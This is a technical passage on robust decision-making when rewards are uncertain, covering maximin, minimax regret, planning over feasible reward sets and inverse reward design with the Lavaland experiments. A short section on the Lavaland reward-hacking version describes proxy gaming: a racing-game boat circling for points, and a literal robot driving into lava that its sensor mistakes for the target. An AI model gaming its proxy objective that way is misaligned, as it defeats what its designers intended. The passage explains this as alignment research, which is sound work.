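In the treatment example, only maximin guarantees a 50% success rate, while minimax regret allows the rate to fall to 37%. This guarantee is a good reason to choose maximin when results below some level would be disastrous and the old treatment is safely above that level, but a weaker reason when the old treatment is merely familiar.

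With a set of priors, the planner can be cautious about averages rather than single states. Suppose the planner considers every prior under which the new treatment's expected success rate is between 0.55 and 0.75. The lowest average is still above the old treatment's 0.5, so everyone gets the new treatment even though a rate of 0.3 remains possible. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, note that agents who update each prior in a set separately do not always learn appropriately. If one prior in a set assigns probability 1 to a rate of 0.3, no number of successes will change it, and the planner will keep everyone on the old treatment forever. Halpern and Leung give each prior a weight, so that priors that predict the data badly can count for less.

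A single prior avoids worst-case reasoning, but the planner has to justify it. The uniform prior in the example isn't neutral, because it depends on the scale. Suppose the planner measures the new treatment by how many patients a doctor must treat for each success, a number between 1.1 and 3.3. A uniform prior over that number implies an expected success rate of 0.494, so everyone stays on the old treatment and the largest regret doubles to 0.4. A Bayesian would answer that a prior should come from experience with similar treatments, not from a default. This is a strong answer where such experience exists, because maximin and minimax regret both make no use of that experience.

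Minimax regret gives the same share on either scale, provided the planner still measures losses in success rates. But the share depends on the ends of the interval, even if those values are very unlikely. If a critic shows that the new treatment might work for only 10% of patients, the recommended share falls from two thirds to a half.

The best-known weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose everyone must get the same treatment and there are only two possible states. The new treatment, B, works for 30% of patients in one state and 90% in the other, while the old treatment, A, works for 50% in both. A company then offers a third treatment, C.

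| Treatment | Success rate in state 1 | Success rate in state 2 | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | not offered | 0.7 |

Without C, the planner chooses B. When C is available, the planner switches to A, even though C has the largest regret of the three and A and B have not changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Neither maximin nor expected value has this problem.

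One reply is that C is relevant because it raises what the planner could achieve in state 1 to 80%, so choosing B now gives up much more in that state. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) goes further and treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. This makes the pattern understandable, but a planner who uses the rule should still worry about who draws up the list of options, because a company could change the decision from B to A by proposing a treatment it never expects to sell.

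Maximin and minimax regret compare amounts of welfare across states. This works for success rates but is a problem for reward functions with different zero points and units.

Splitting patients between treatments also raises an ethical objection, because people with identical symptoms receive different care. Manski replies that they are treated equally beforehand, since every patient has the same chance as the others of getting a given treatment, and that societies accept this kind of equality in random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. Clinical trials also rely on it, and medical ethics permits trials only when nobody knows which treatment is better. But Manski concedes that democracies ordinarily expect people in the same position to get the same result, and that some democracies may insist on this for medical treatment and give up the benefits of splitting.

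### Deciding from a noisy estimate

So far the planner has known the ends of the interval exactly. Real planners estimate them from samples, so they face sampling error as well as partial identification. Wald's theory, which covers this case, measures how well a procedure for turning data into decisions performs on average over repeated samples.

Suppose a trial estimates how many percentage points better a new treatment is than the old one. The estimate's error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The participants were volunteers, which creates an identification problem because the effect in the whole population could differ from the effect among volunteers by up to $k$ points in either direction.

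Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that dominance eliminates no procedures in problems like this one. If $k$ were zero, dominance would leave only procedures that adopt the new treatment when the estimate exceeds some threshold. With $k$ above zero, even adopting the treatment only after very bad results is an undominated procedure.

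The proof starts with effects among volunteers that are close enough to zero that the effect in the whole population could be positive or negative. A rival procedure that adopts the treatment more often than the original would do worse if the population effect is negative, and one that adopts it less often would do worse if it is positive. So to dominate the original, a rival must adopt the treatment exactly as often, on average, for every one of these volunteer effects. With normally distributed errors, only an identical procedure can do that.

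Maximin, by contrast, settles the choice too quickly. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in this setting a maximin planner can do no better than to keep the old treatment, whatever the trial finds. This is because the new treatment is harmful in some of the states the planner considers possible, and any chance of adopting it lowers welfare in those states.

Minimax regret does use the data. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) gives the solution for a single estimate. If $k$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$, the planner should adopt the new treatment whenever the estimate is positive, just as if $k$ were zero. With $\sigma$ at 5 points, this applies to any $k$ up to about 6.3 points. Near zero, sampling error already makes the decision close to a coin toss, so the planner doesn't need to hedge further. If $k$ is much larger than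 the sampling error, a treatment with a large benefit in the population can reliably produce negative estimates among volunteers, and a planner who followed the sign of the estimate would almost always reject it.

For larger values of $k$, the planner can use a sloping rule. The share on the new treatment is zero if the estimate is below $-k^*$, rises in a straight line, and reaches 100% at $k^*$, where $k^*$ is the positive solution of

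$$\frac{k^*}{2k} - \frac{1}{2} + \Phi\left(-\frac{k^*}{\sigma}\right) = 0$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ at 5 and $k$ at 10, $k^*$ is about 9.4. An estimate of 5 points then puts 77% of patients on the new treatment. An estimate of 9.5 puts everyone on it, although the estimated range for the true effect, from −0.5 to 19.5, still includes some harm.

By contrast, a conventional two-sided significance test at the 5% level would keep everyone on the old treatment until the estimate reached 9.8 points, even if $k$ were zero. Manski objects that such tests fix the chance of one kind of mistake at an arbitrary level, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do. Expected regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the welfare lost, so it measures both kinds of mistake in the same units.

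Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when $k$ is large enough, the sloping rule is one of infinitely many rules that minimize the largest regret. Another is an S-shaped rule that Stoye had found earlier, which gives the new treatment to 79% of patients at an estimate of 5 points and to 95% at 10 points, where the sloping rule gives it to everyone. Any mixture of these two rules is also optimal by the same standard, so a planner who adopts minimax regret still has to decide which rule to use.

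Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the sloping rule because it splits patients over a narrow range of estimates. They prove that this range is the narrowest among all optimal rules in a broad class, where the share treated rises smoothly and symmetrically with the estimate. In their worked example, the sloping rule also has lower regret than the S-shaped rule at almost every value of the effect that the trial measures. A planner who refuses to split patients could decide by a meaningless detail of the data instead of a coin flip, such as whether the estimate's last digit is odd. In theory, that would achieve nearly the same regret, but the treatment might then be approved at an estimate of 4.1 and rejected at 4.2.

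The case for splitting is stronger if large losses matter disproportionately. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that when a planner judges procedures by the square of regret, for example, all-or-nothing rules can be worse than fractional ones, even without an identification problem.

Qiu and Stoye apply the sloping rule to whether a Colombian programme that subsidised college for able students from poorer families should save money by raising its required test score by 8, 32 or 38 points. The data show how much the subsidy increased college attendance among students at the cutoff, but the students who would lose it scored above the cutoff. Qiu and Stoye therefore assume that the effect on the probability of attending changes by at most 0.005, 0.01 or 0.015 per point of test score. They estimate that raising the cutoff would lose about $6,350 per affected student, with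 a possible error from identification of between $974 and $12,237.

For the 8-point increase, the rule leaves the cutoff unchanged under all three assumptions. For the 38-point increase, it raises the cutoff with probability zero under the strictest assumption, 11% under the middle one and 24% under the loosest. The students and their results are the same in each case, and Qiu and Stoye admit they chose the three limits ad hoc.

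## Planning against every candidate reward

The planners in the last section compared a few options in terms of one unknown number. A robot that acts over many steps has to choose a policy, and even a toy problem with ten states and five actions has almost ten million policies that always take the same action in a given state. The feasible set may also contain infinitely many reward functions. If the reward depends on a known set of features, a planner can still find the maximin policy exactly without checking every policy or every reward function.

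A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, such as whether the robot's wheels are on paper. Suppose the reward in state $s$ is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the state's $k$ features and the unknown weights $w$ measure how much the person cares about each. The average total reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

is the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy produces on average. If a route keeps the robot on bare floor for 20 seconds and on paper for three, $\mu$ is $(20, 3)$, ignoring discounting. With weights of −1 and −10 the route is worth −50. Policies with the same feature expectations are worth the same under every candidate, so the planner can choose $\mu$ first and work out the policy afterwards.

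The maximin choice then becomes a game. The agent picks $\mu$ from the set $P_F$ of feature expectations that some policy can achieve, and an imaginary adversary picks $w$ from the feasible set $P_R$ to make $w \cdot \mu$ as low as possible. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, write the agent's side as a linear program:

$$\max_{\mu \in P_F,\; z} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \leq w \cdot \mu \text{ for every } w \in P_R.$$

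Here $z$ is the reward the agent can guarantee. The adversary is only a device for calculating the worst case, not an assumption that the person wants the robot to fail.

The agent may have to act at random. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a minimal example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, where the agent doesn't know which is which. Either action alone guarantees nothing, but tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5 a step on average, or 5 in total with a discount rate of 0.9. An agent that could see its rewards would identify the good action after one step and raise the total to 9.5. This gain depends on those two reward functions being the only candidates. If every mixture of them is also possible, the adversary can make both actions worth 0.5, and the guarantee falls back to 5. A maximin planner with that larger feasible set therefore has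 no reason to give up any value to observe its rewards.

### Solving the game

If the feasible set is a finite list, or if finitely many linear inequalities describe it, the planner can use standard linear programming software. Huang and colleagues' case is harder because their feasible set comes from an expert's behaviour. They assume the expert's policy falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon$, which gives a separate inequality for every policy the expert could have followed instead.

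Their exact solution uses the ellipsoid method. The algorithm starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the answer and tests the point at its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the algorithm discards the half that the constraint rules out, draws a smaller ellipsoid around what is left, and tests the new centre. It doesn't need the full list of constraints, only a way to find one that the current point violates.

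An ordinary planning algorithm can find these violations. To test whether weights $w$ are feasible, it computes the best policy under $w$. If that policy beats the expert by more than $\epsilon$, then $w$ violates the constraint comparing the two policies. To test a proposed guarantee $z$ for some $\mu$, the algorithm finds the feasible weights that minimize $w \cdot \mu$ and rejects $z$ if the minimum is below it. Computing time grows only polynomially with problem size, but the method runs one ellipsoid search inside another and is slow in practice.

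Huang and colleagues therefore use a second method, follow-the-perturbed-leader, in which the two players repeat the game for $T$ rounds. Each round, the agent computes the best policy for the sum of all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, plus some random noise. The adversary then picks the feasible weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past feature expectations, again with noise. Finally, the agent draws one of its $T$ policies at random and follows it. With probability at least $1 - 2\xi$, the guaranteed reward is within

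$$\frac{k^2\left(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the true maximin value.

This bound is very loose. On a grid of 50 by 50 squares with 25 features, the method seemed to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. After that many rounds, the bound at 90% confidence still allows an error of about 450, although no policy on such a grid can be worth more than 20 if the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each square has one feature. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about 65 million rounds. The evidence that the method works in a realistic number of rounds is therefore experimental.

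### Unfamiliar ground

In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, each with a penalty between 0 and 0.5 per square, to reach a target with a reward of 10. The agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid, where a fifth of the squares were a type the expert had never encountered. Over 100 runs, the maximin agent never entered the unfamiliar terrain, and it used the other four types in about the same proportions as the expert. A comparison agent that assigned the new terrain a random penalty between 0 and 1 often walked across it. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maximin agent kept further away from the unfamiliar squares but still landed on a few.

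This resembles the robot going around the drawings, by design. Huang and colleagues kept only maps on which the agent could reach the target under any feasible weights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when unfamiliar ground blocks every path. The comparison agent was also a weak baseline. An agent that simply assigned the largest penalty to anything new would probably have avoided the fifth terrain too.

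The second experiment shows that caution can reduce the reward an agent earns. A cart earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole balanced. Huang and colleagues added a blue zone to the left of the centre, where each step lost 2 points, and a yellow zone to the right, where each step earned 2 extra. Expert A had learned with only the blue zone present, and expert B with only the yellow one. An agent given only expert A's behaviour stayed in a narrow strip slightly right of the centre and avoided both zones, although the yellow one would have tripled its points. When the agent also had expert B's behaviour, it ranged further to the right. Expert B's behaviour ruled out the candidate rewards under which the yellow zone was harmful, which more data from expert A could not have done.

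### Two routes

A maximin agent that learns from an expert may do something the expert never did. Huang and colleagues describe an expert who takes a route worth 100 under one candidate reward function and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. They set $\epsilon$ at 25, so both candidates and any mixture of them fit the expert's behavior.

A maximin agent takes the second route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. An agent that must do at least as well as the expert under every candidate has to take the expert's route, because the second route is worth 10 less under the first candidate. An agent that minimises its largest expected regret randomises between the routes. If it takes the expert's route with probability $p$, its expected regret is $10(1 - p)$ under the first candidate and $20p$ under the second. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $p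 = 1/3$, where both are about 6.7.

Presuming a more skilled expert (a smaller $\epsilon$) rules out mixtures that lean heavily towards the second candidate, so the worst value of the expert's route rises to $90 - \epsilon$ for any $\epsilon$ up to 20.

| Largest shortfall allowed for the expert | Worst value of the expert's route | Maximin choice | Largest regret of that choice | Minimax-regret probability of the expert's route | Largest regret of the mix |
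|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | Second route | 10 | 91% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 80 | Second route | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 25 | 70 | Second route | 10 | 33% | 6.7 |

Even if the expert is almost perfect, the maximin agent gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The minimax regret agent makes better use of the expert's skill because it follows a better expert more often.

Maximin also requires the candidates to share a zero point. Suppose we subtract 30 from the first candidate's values for both routes, leaving 70 and 60. The expert's route still guarantees 70, but the second route now guarantees only 60, so the maximin agent switches to the expert's route. The regrets stay the same. Potential shaping can produce this kind of shift, so we can't tell from a recording of the expert which set of numbers is right.

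Scale causes a similar problem. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it. If the feasible set includes this function, no policy can guarantee more than zero, and maximin ranks equally all policies that earn a positive reward under every other candidate. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, exclude this case by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. They note that a constant reward function still meets these conditions, and it doesn't separate good behaviour from bad either.

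Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remove the ambiguity that reward shaping creates before they plan. They fix the potential of the starting state at zero, so that shaping does not change any policy's total reward, and keep one representative of each group of reward functions that differ only by shaping. This leaves the maximin value unchanged but makes it easier for the adversary to search for the worst reward function. In large problems the adversary searches in small, noisy steps, and many of them would otherwise go into changes that do not affect any policy's total reward.

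Liu and colleagues' method beat standard robust training on all eight simulated control tasks and video games they tried, by between 9% and 108% under the original rewards. Their feasible sets contain every reward function within some distance of a given one, rather than every reward function that fits a person's behaviour. The method helped less when the training rewards were badly wrong. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with rewards that could also favour walking backwards, then scored it on walking forwards. Removing the shaping raised its score from −260 to −188, but the same method scored about 3,400 when the training rewards were correct.

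### Planning for the smallest regret

Minimax regret avoids the problem with zero points but takes more computing. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a policy by its visitation frequencies $f$, the discounted amount of time it spends on each action in each state. A policy's value is then $r \cdot f$, where $r$ lists the reward for every pair of state and action. Their program is

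$$\min_{f,\,\delta} \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad r \cdot g - r \cdot f \leq \delta \text{ for every feasible } r \text{ and every policy } g.$$

The adversary now picks both a reward function $r$ and a rival policy $g$ that does well under it. If the feasible set is a short list, the planner can compute the best achievable value for each candidate in advance, which makes the problem as easy as maximin. But in Regan and Boutilier's random test problems, each of 50 rewards could vary independently between two bounds, so the feasible set had more than a quadrillion corners.

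Constraint generation handles this by adding constraints only as needed. A master problem finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the pairs $(r, g)$ collected so far. A subproblem then finds the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the master problem's value, the pair is added to the collection and the process repeats. If the two are equal, the policy is optimal.

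In the two-route example, suppose the master problem starts with no constraints and its solution happens to be the second route. Solving the subproblem gives a regret of 10, measured under the first candidate against the expert's route. Adding that constraint changes the master problem's solution to the expert's route, and the subproblem then gives a regret of 20 under the second candidate. With both constraints, the solution is to take the expert's route with probability one third. No regret in the subproblem is then above 6.7, so the search ends.

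The subproblem takes most of the computing time because it multiplies an unknown $r$ by an unknown $g$, so it is not a linear program. Regan and Boutilier give the adversary a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, which is practical only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values is much faster. On their random problems, this kept the average error in minimax regret well below 10%, and it solved a problem with 90 states and ten actions in under three seconds. But it can miss the worst pair of $r$ and $g$, so the computed regret may be too low and can't serve as a guarantee. Regan and Boutilier wanted the calculation mainly for choosing questions to ask the user, where a small error matters less.

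*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) builds on a different approach, which first lists every policy that is optimal under at least one reward function. The planner can then compare a candidate policy with those on the list.

### Why regret doesn't split into steps

Planners usually solve long problems by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end, one step at a time. Maximin can work this way if the reward in each state can vary independently of the rewards in other states. Grand-Clément shows that otherwise the maximin policy may depend on where the agent starts, so there may be no single best action for each state.

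Regret is more troublesome. Suppose a robot that knows nothing about the woman places her chair by the desk or the window, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. Each place has a value between 0 and 1 that stays the same all day. If the robot chooses the desk in the morning and the window in the afternoon, the worst possible total is zero, since both places may be worth nothing. Adding the worst cases for the morning and the afternoon also gives zero.

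This plan's largest possible regret is 1. If one place is worth 1 and the other 0, she gets 1 when she could have had 2. If the planner calculates the largest regret separately for the morning and the afternoon, the adversary can make the window the good place in the morning and the desk the good place in the afternoon. The total regret is then 2, although no single reward function fits both halves of the day. Leaving the chair by the desk all day can produce a regret of 2 under a single reward function, so the split calculation rates the two plans as equal even though moving the chair halves the possible loss.

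For any one reward function, regret adds up over steps. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the regret from a state is the loss from the next action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, plus the average regret from the next state. Rigter's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), includes the method built on this equation. The method is exact if the unknowns are independent. If they are linked, it plans in blocks of several steps and trades computing time against solution quality. A person's values are usually linked, since someone who minds wheel marks on paper in the study probably minds them in the hall.

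Some users also need a policy without randomness, one that takes a fixed action in each state. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study such policies when the candidate environments may differ in their rewards and in where actions lead. They prove that finding the single policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches a tree of partly specified policies and drops any branch that cannot beat the best policy found so far.

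KAPS can also prepare several policies for an agent that will learn which candidate reward is true just before it acts. In all of Lutz and colleagues' benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, often to almost zero. In the two-route example, an agent that has prepared both routes and then learns which candidate is true has no regret.

Researchers have also used the same game to train agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a rule in which an adversary chooses the mix of training levels that maximizes the agent's expected regret. Learning algorithms rarely find exact optima, so the paper also defines versions of the rule in which the agent, or both players, need only be approximately optimal.

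### The loss that remains

Lazzati and Metelli have a measure for the worst loss that remains after the best robust choice. They call it the uninformativeness of the evidence for a given task:

$$\mathcal{I} = \min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. When the task is planning, the loss is regret, so the uninformativeness in the two-route example is 6.7.

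Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies this to estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It searches the feasible set for the largest and smallest possible differences in value, $M$ and $m$, and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most $(M - m)/2$.

Six pieces of feedback from Alice, the simulated driver, showed only that her preference for steering right was between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates it at 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. An algorithm that adopts an arbitrary candidate could answer 1.02 when the truth is −0.62, an error of 1.64, which is twice Rob-ReL's maximum. The true strength was 0.39, so Rob-ReL's actual error was only 0.19, but an observer who had only the feedback couldn't be sure that Alice preferred steering right.

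Lazzati and Metelli prove that, given enough data, the actual loss is at most $\mathcal{I}$ plus a sampling error that the observer can make as small as desired. More recordings of the same policies reduce the sampling error but not $\mathcal{I}$.

When the loss behaves like a distance, robustness can at most halve the worst-case loss, because any answer is at least half the range's width away from one end. In planning, it can cut that loss by more than half. In the two-place study, a robot that adopted the indifferent candidate could lose everything there was to gain, but one that copied the woman would lose nothing. In the two-route example, planning for an arbitrary candidate can lose 20, three times as much as the best mix.

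The best robust choice may also be an action that isn't the best under any candidate. Suppose one action is worth 1 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.5 under both. Tossing a coin between the first two limits regret to 0.5 on average, but the third action limits it to 0.5 every time, which matters if the agent acts only once. An algorithm that picks one reward function from the feasible set and plans for it has no reason to favor the third action, because that action at best ties with the other two.

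*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes the centre of the feasible set as a less arbitrary representative and gives formulas for computing it from only the person's policy and the states they visited. But the centre is an average, so, like a uniform prior, it doesn't limit the worst loss.

If the uninformativeness is too high, the planner can look for different evidence, such as behavior from a new demonstrator. Kim and colleagues prove that even an imperfect newcomer is guaranteed to shrink the feasible set if the newcomer's allowed shortfall is small enough. It must be less than the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators didn't cover, divided by the number of pairs they did cover. If they covered 20 pairs and the newcomer spends half the time on other pairs, the shortfall must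 be below 0.025, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less skilled newcomer may still help.

The planner can also make a stronger assumption about the existing evidence. Lazzati and Metelli warn that this reduces the error the planner can measure but introduces an error it can't measure. In the two-route example, assuming that the expert falls short by at most 1 instead of 25 lowers the calculated regret from 6.7 to 0.9. But if the expert actually falls short by 20, the resulting mix has a regret of 18.

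## Inverse reward design: treating the stated objective as evidence

Programmers often write a reward function themselves instead of inferring one from behaviour. They adjust the numbers until the machine behaves well, then let it treat the result as a complete account of what they want. Suppose the woman does this with her robot, and a rug lies between the study door and the window. She deducts 1 point for each second of the journey and 2 more for each second on the rug. She watches the robot drive around the rug a few times and is satisfied. Her rule has no penalty for driving over paper, because there was none on the floor that day. A robot that takes the rule literally will drive over her drawings to save three seconds.

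Researchers call a reward function like hers a proxy reward, since it may differ from the one she intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the proxy only as evidence about the true reward, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Her rule is good evidence that she minds wheels on the rug, because without the penalty the robot would have crossed it in front of her. But it is no evidence about paper, because the robot would have behaved the same way in the room where she tested it whatever number she had given paper.

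Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy reward and the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". A robot can interpret a proxy reward the same way, by comparing it with the other proxy rewards the designer could have written.

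### From the written rule to the true one

Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer writes, $w^*$ the true weights, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the feature expectations that the robot produces in the training environment when it plans for $\tilde{w}$. The observation model is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}).$$

A designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in training. This is the noisy model of choice again, applied to rules instead of routes, and $\beta$ measures how good the person is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate $w$ once the robot has read the proxy:

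$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \phi_v)\, dv.$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $v$ runs over all the proxies the designer could have written, and $\phi_v$ is the behaviour $v$ would have produced.

Suppose crossing the rug in the study takes 10 seconds, four of them on the rug, and going around takes 12. The woman could have written her rule with or without the rug penalty. She may or may not really mind the rug, and a second on paper may be worth −10 or +10 to her. The positive value is odd, but the robot initially knows nothing about paper, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a symmetric prior. With $\beta$ at 1 and all four candidates equally likely beforehand, the calculation goes as follows.

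| True value per second on the rug | True value per second on paper | Worth of going around | Worth of crossing the rug | Chance that she writes the penalty | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | −12 | −18 | 99.8% | 45% |
| −2 | +10 | −12 | −18 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 0 | −10 | −12 | −10 | 11.9% | 5% |
| 0 | +10 | −12 | −10 | 11.9% | 5% |

Reading the rule raises the probability that she minds the rug from 50% to 89%, and leaves the two values for paper equally likely.

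All of this learning comes from the normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$. Going around has a reward of −12 under every candidate, so the numerator is the same in all four rows. The constant also takes into account how well the other rule would have done under each candidate. If the woman didn't mind the rug, she could have done better by leaving the penalty out.

The constant also makes the method computationally demanding. The example has only two possible rules, but a designer who can pick any number for each weight has infinitely many. The constant is then an integral over all of them, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find what each rule contributes. Statisticians call such posteriors doubly intractable, because each candidate has its own normalising constant in addition to the usual one for the whole distribution.

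Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The robot plans once for each sampled proxy and reuses the results for every candidate. They found it helped to add a term for the behaviour that is best under the candidate itself. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and the added term is the largest by definition. If the sample in the study contained only the rule with the penalty, the robot would learn nothing about the rug. With the extra term, it puts the probability that she minds the rug at 81%, fairly close to the exact 89%.

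The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies. The robot plans for the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations by a person, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be, the larger $\beta$ is. This works because the proxy matters only through the behaviour it produces in training. As $\beta$ grows, the posterior rules out every candidate under which some other available proxy would have done better. If the designer could have produced any behaviour she liked, the remaining candidates are the feasible set for a person who acts optimally, given in the first row of the table in the section on fitting reward functions to data.

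The method relies on the designer having tuned the proxy to a known environment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and has engineers adjust a robot's incentives until it behaves well there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, treats the proxy as independent of the environment once the true reward is given. If nobody fitted the proxy's numbers to a particular environment, the robot can't use that environment to tell which numbers were tested. Hadfield-Menell also conceded that his model leaves out the information in the designers' choice of test environments, which they make partly to communicate what they think is important.

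### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. The experiment has four versions.

| Version | What the robot observes | How lava can mislead a literal robot |
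|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Training never tested the proxy's weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell and no lava indicator | A reward fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
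| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier may label lava as target |

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer didn't intend. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Points and winning had seemed to go together, just as the two sensors agree on the training maps. A robot that takes the proxy literally and relies on the sensor that reads lava as the target may drive to the lava if it is closer than the target. Under inverse reward design, a reward function that puts the same weights on the other sensor is just as likely, so a cautious robot goes to a cell that both sensors read as the target.

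In the harder versions, each terrain produces readings scattered around its own average. The proxy gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The three familiar terrains have only three average readings, so the training behaviour constrains the weights mainly along a few of the 50 dimensions. Lava's readings also differ from the familiar ones along other dimensions, so some of the likely candidates penalise it heavily.

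The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report these shares only as bars, on scales marked up to 40% for the two simple versions and 80% for the two harder ones. In the simple versions and the harder version with raw observations, robots using either approximation entered lava less often than the literal robot. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because mislabeling a single lava cell as target is enough to attract the robot. If a map had five lava cells and the classifier guessed among its three labels at random, it would label at least one lava cell as target 87% of the time.

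Two features of the experiment's design favor the cautious robot. In the simple versions, the experimenters drew the proxy at random, so a robot that followed it literally could seek out lava, a worse error than a designer's oversight would usually cause. A robot that never left its starting square would also get a perfect score. Lavaland therefore provides evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar ground without a label for it, but little evidence about how much useful work a robot gives up to avoid that ground.

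### Planning with the posterior

The caution of Lavaland's robots comes from the planner as well as the posterior. Suppose the robot in the study must now bring the tea past the drawings. The straight route takes 23 seconds, three of them on paper, and the strip by the wall takes 26. If driving on paper is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 a second, its average value is zero. The straight route then averages −23 and the strip −26, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives over the drawings, as the literal robot would.

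When the reward is linear in the features, maximising expected reward under a posterior is the same as planning for the average weights. A robot that knows nothing about the value of paper therefore behaves like one that is certain paper doesn't matter. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that planning this way usually differs little from optimising the proxy itself.

A Bayesian could reply that the prior is wrong. People have usually arranged their surroundings with some care, so driving over something unfamiliar is more likely to do harm than good. If the probability that paper is worth −10 rises above 55%, the strip has the higher expected reward and the robot needs no special rule. Hadfield-Menell largely accepts this. He sees risk aversion as a way to account for possible catastrophes without specifying exactly how likely each kind is. The prior does have to be lopsided. Daniel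 Filan, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that making extreme values more likely in both directions wouldn't help, because they would still cancel out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_1, \ldots, w_N$ from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They do this either once for the whole trajectory $\xi$ or separately at each step:

$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s).$$

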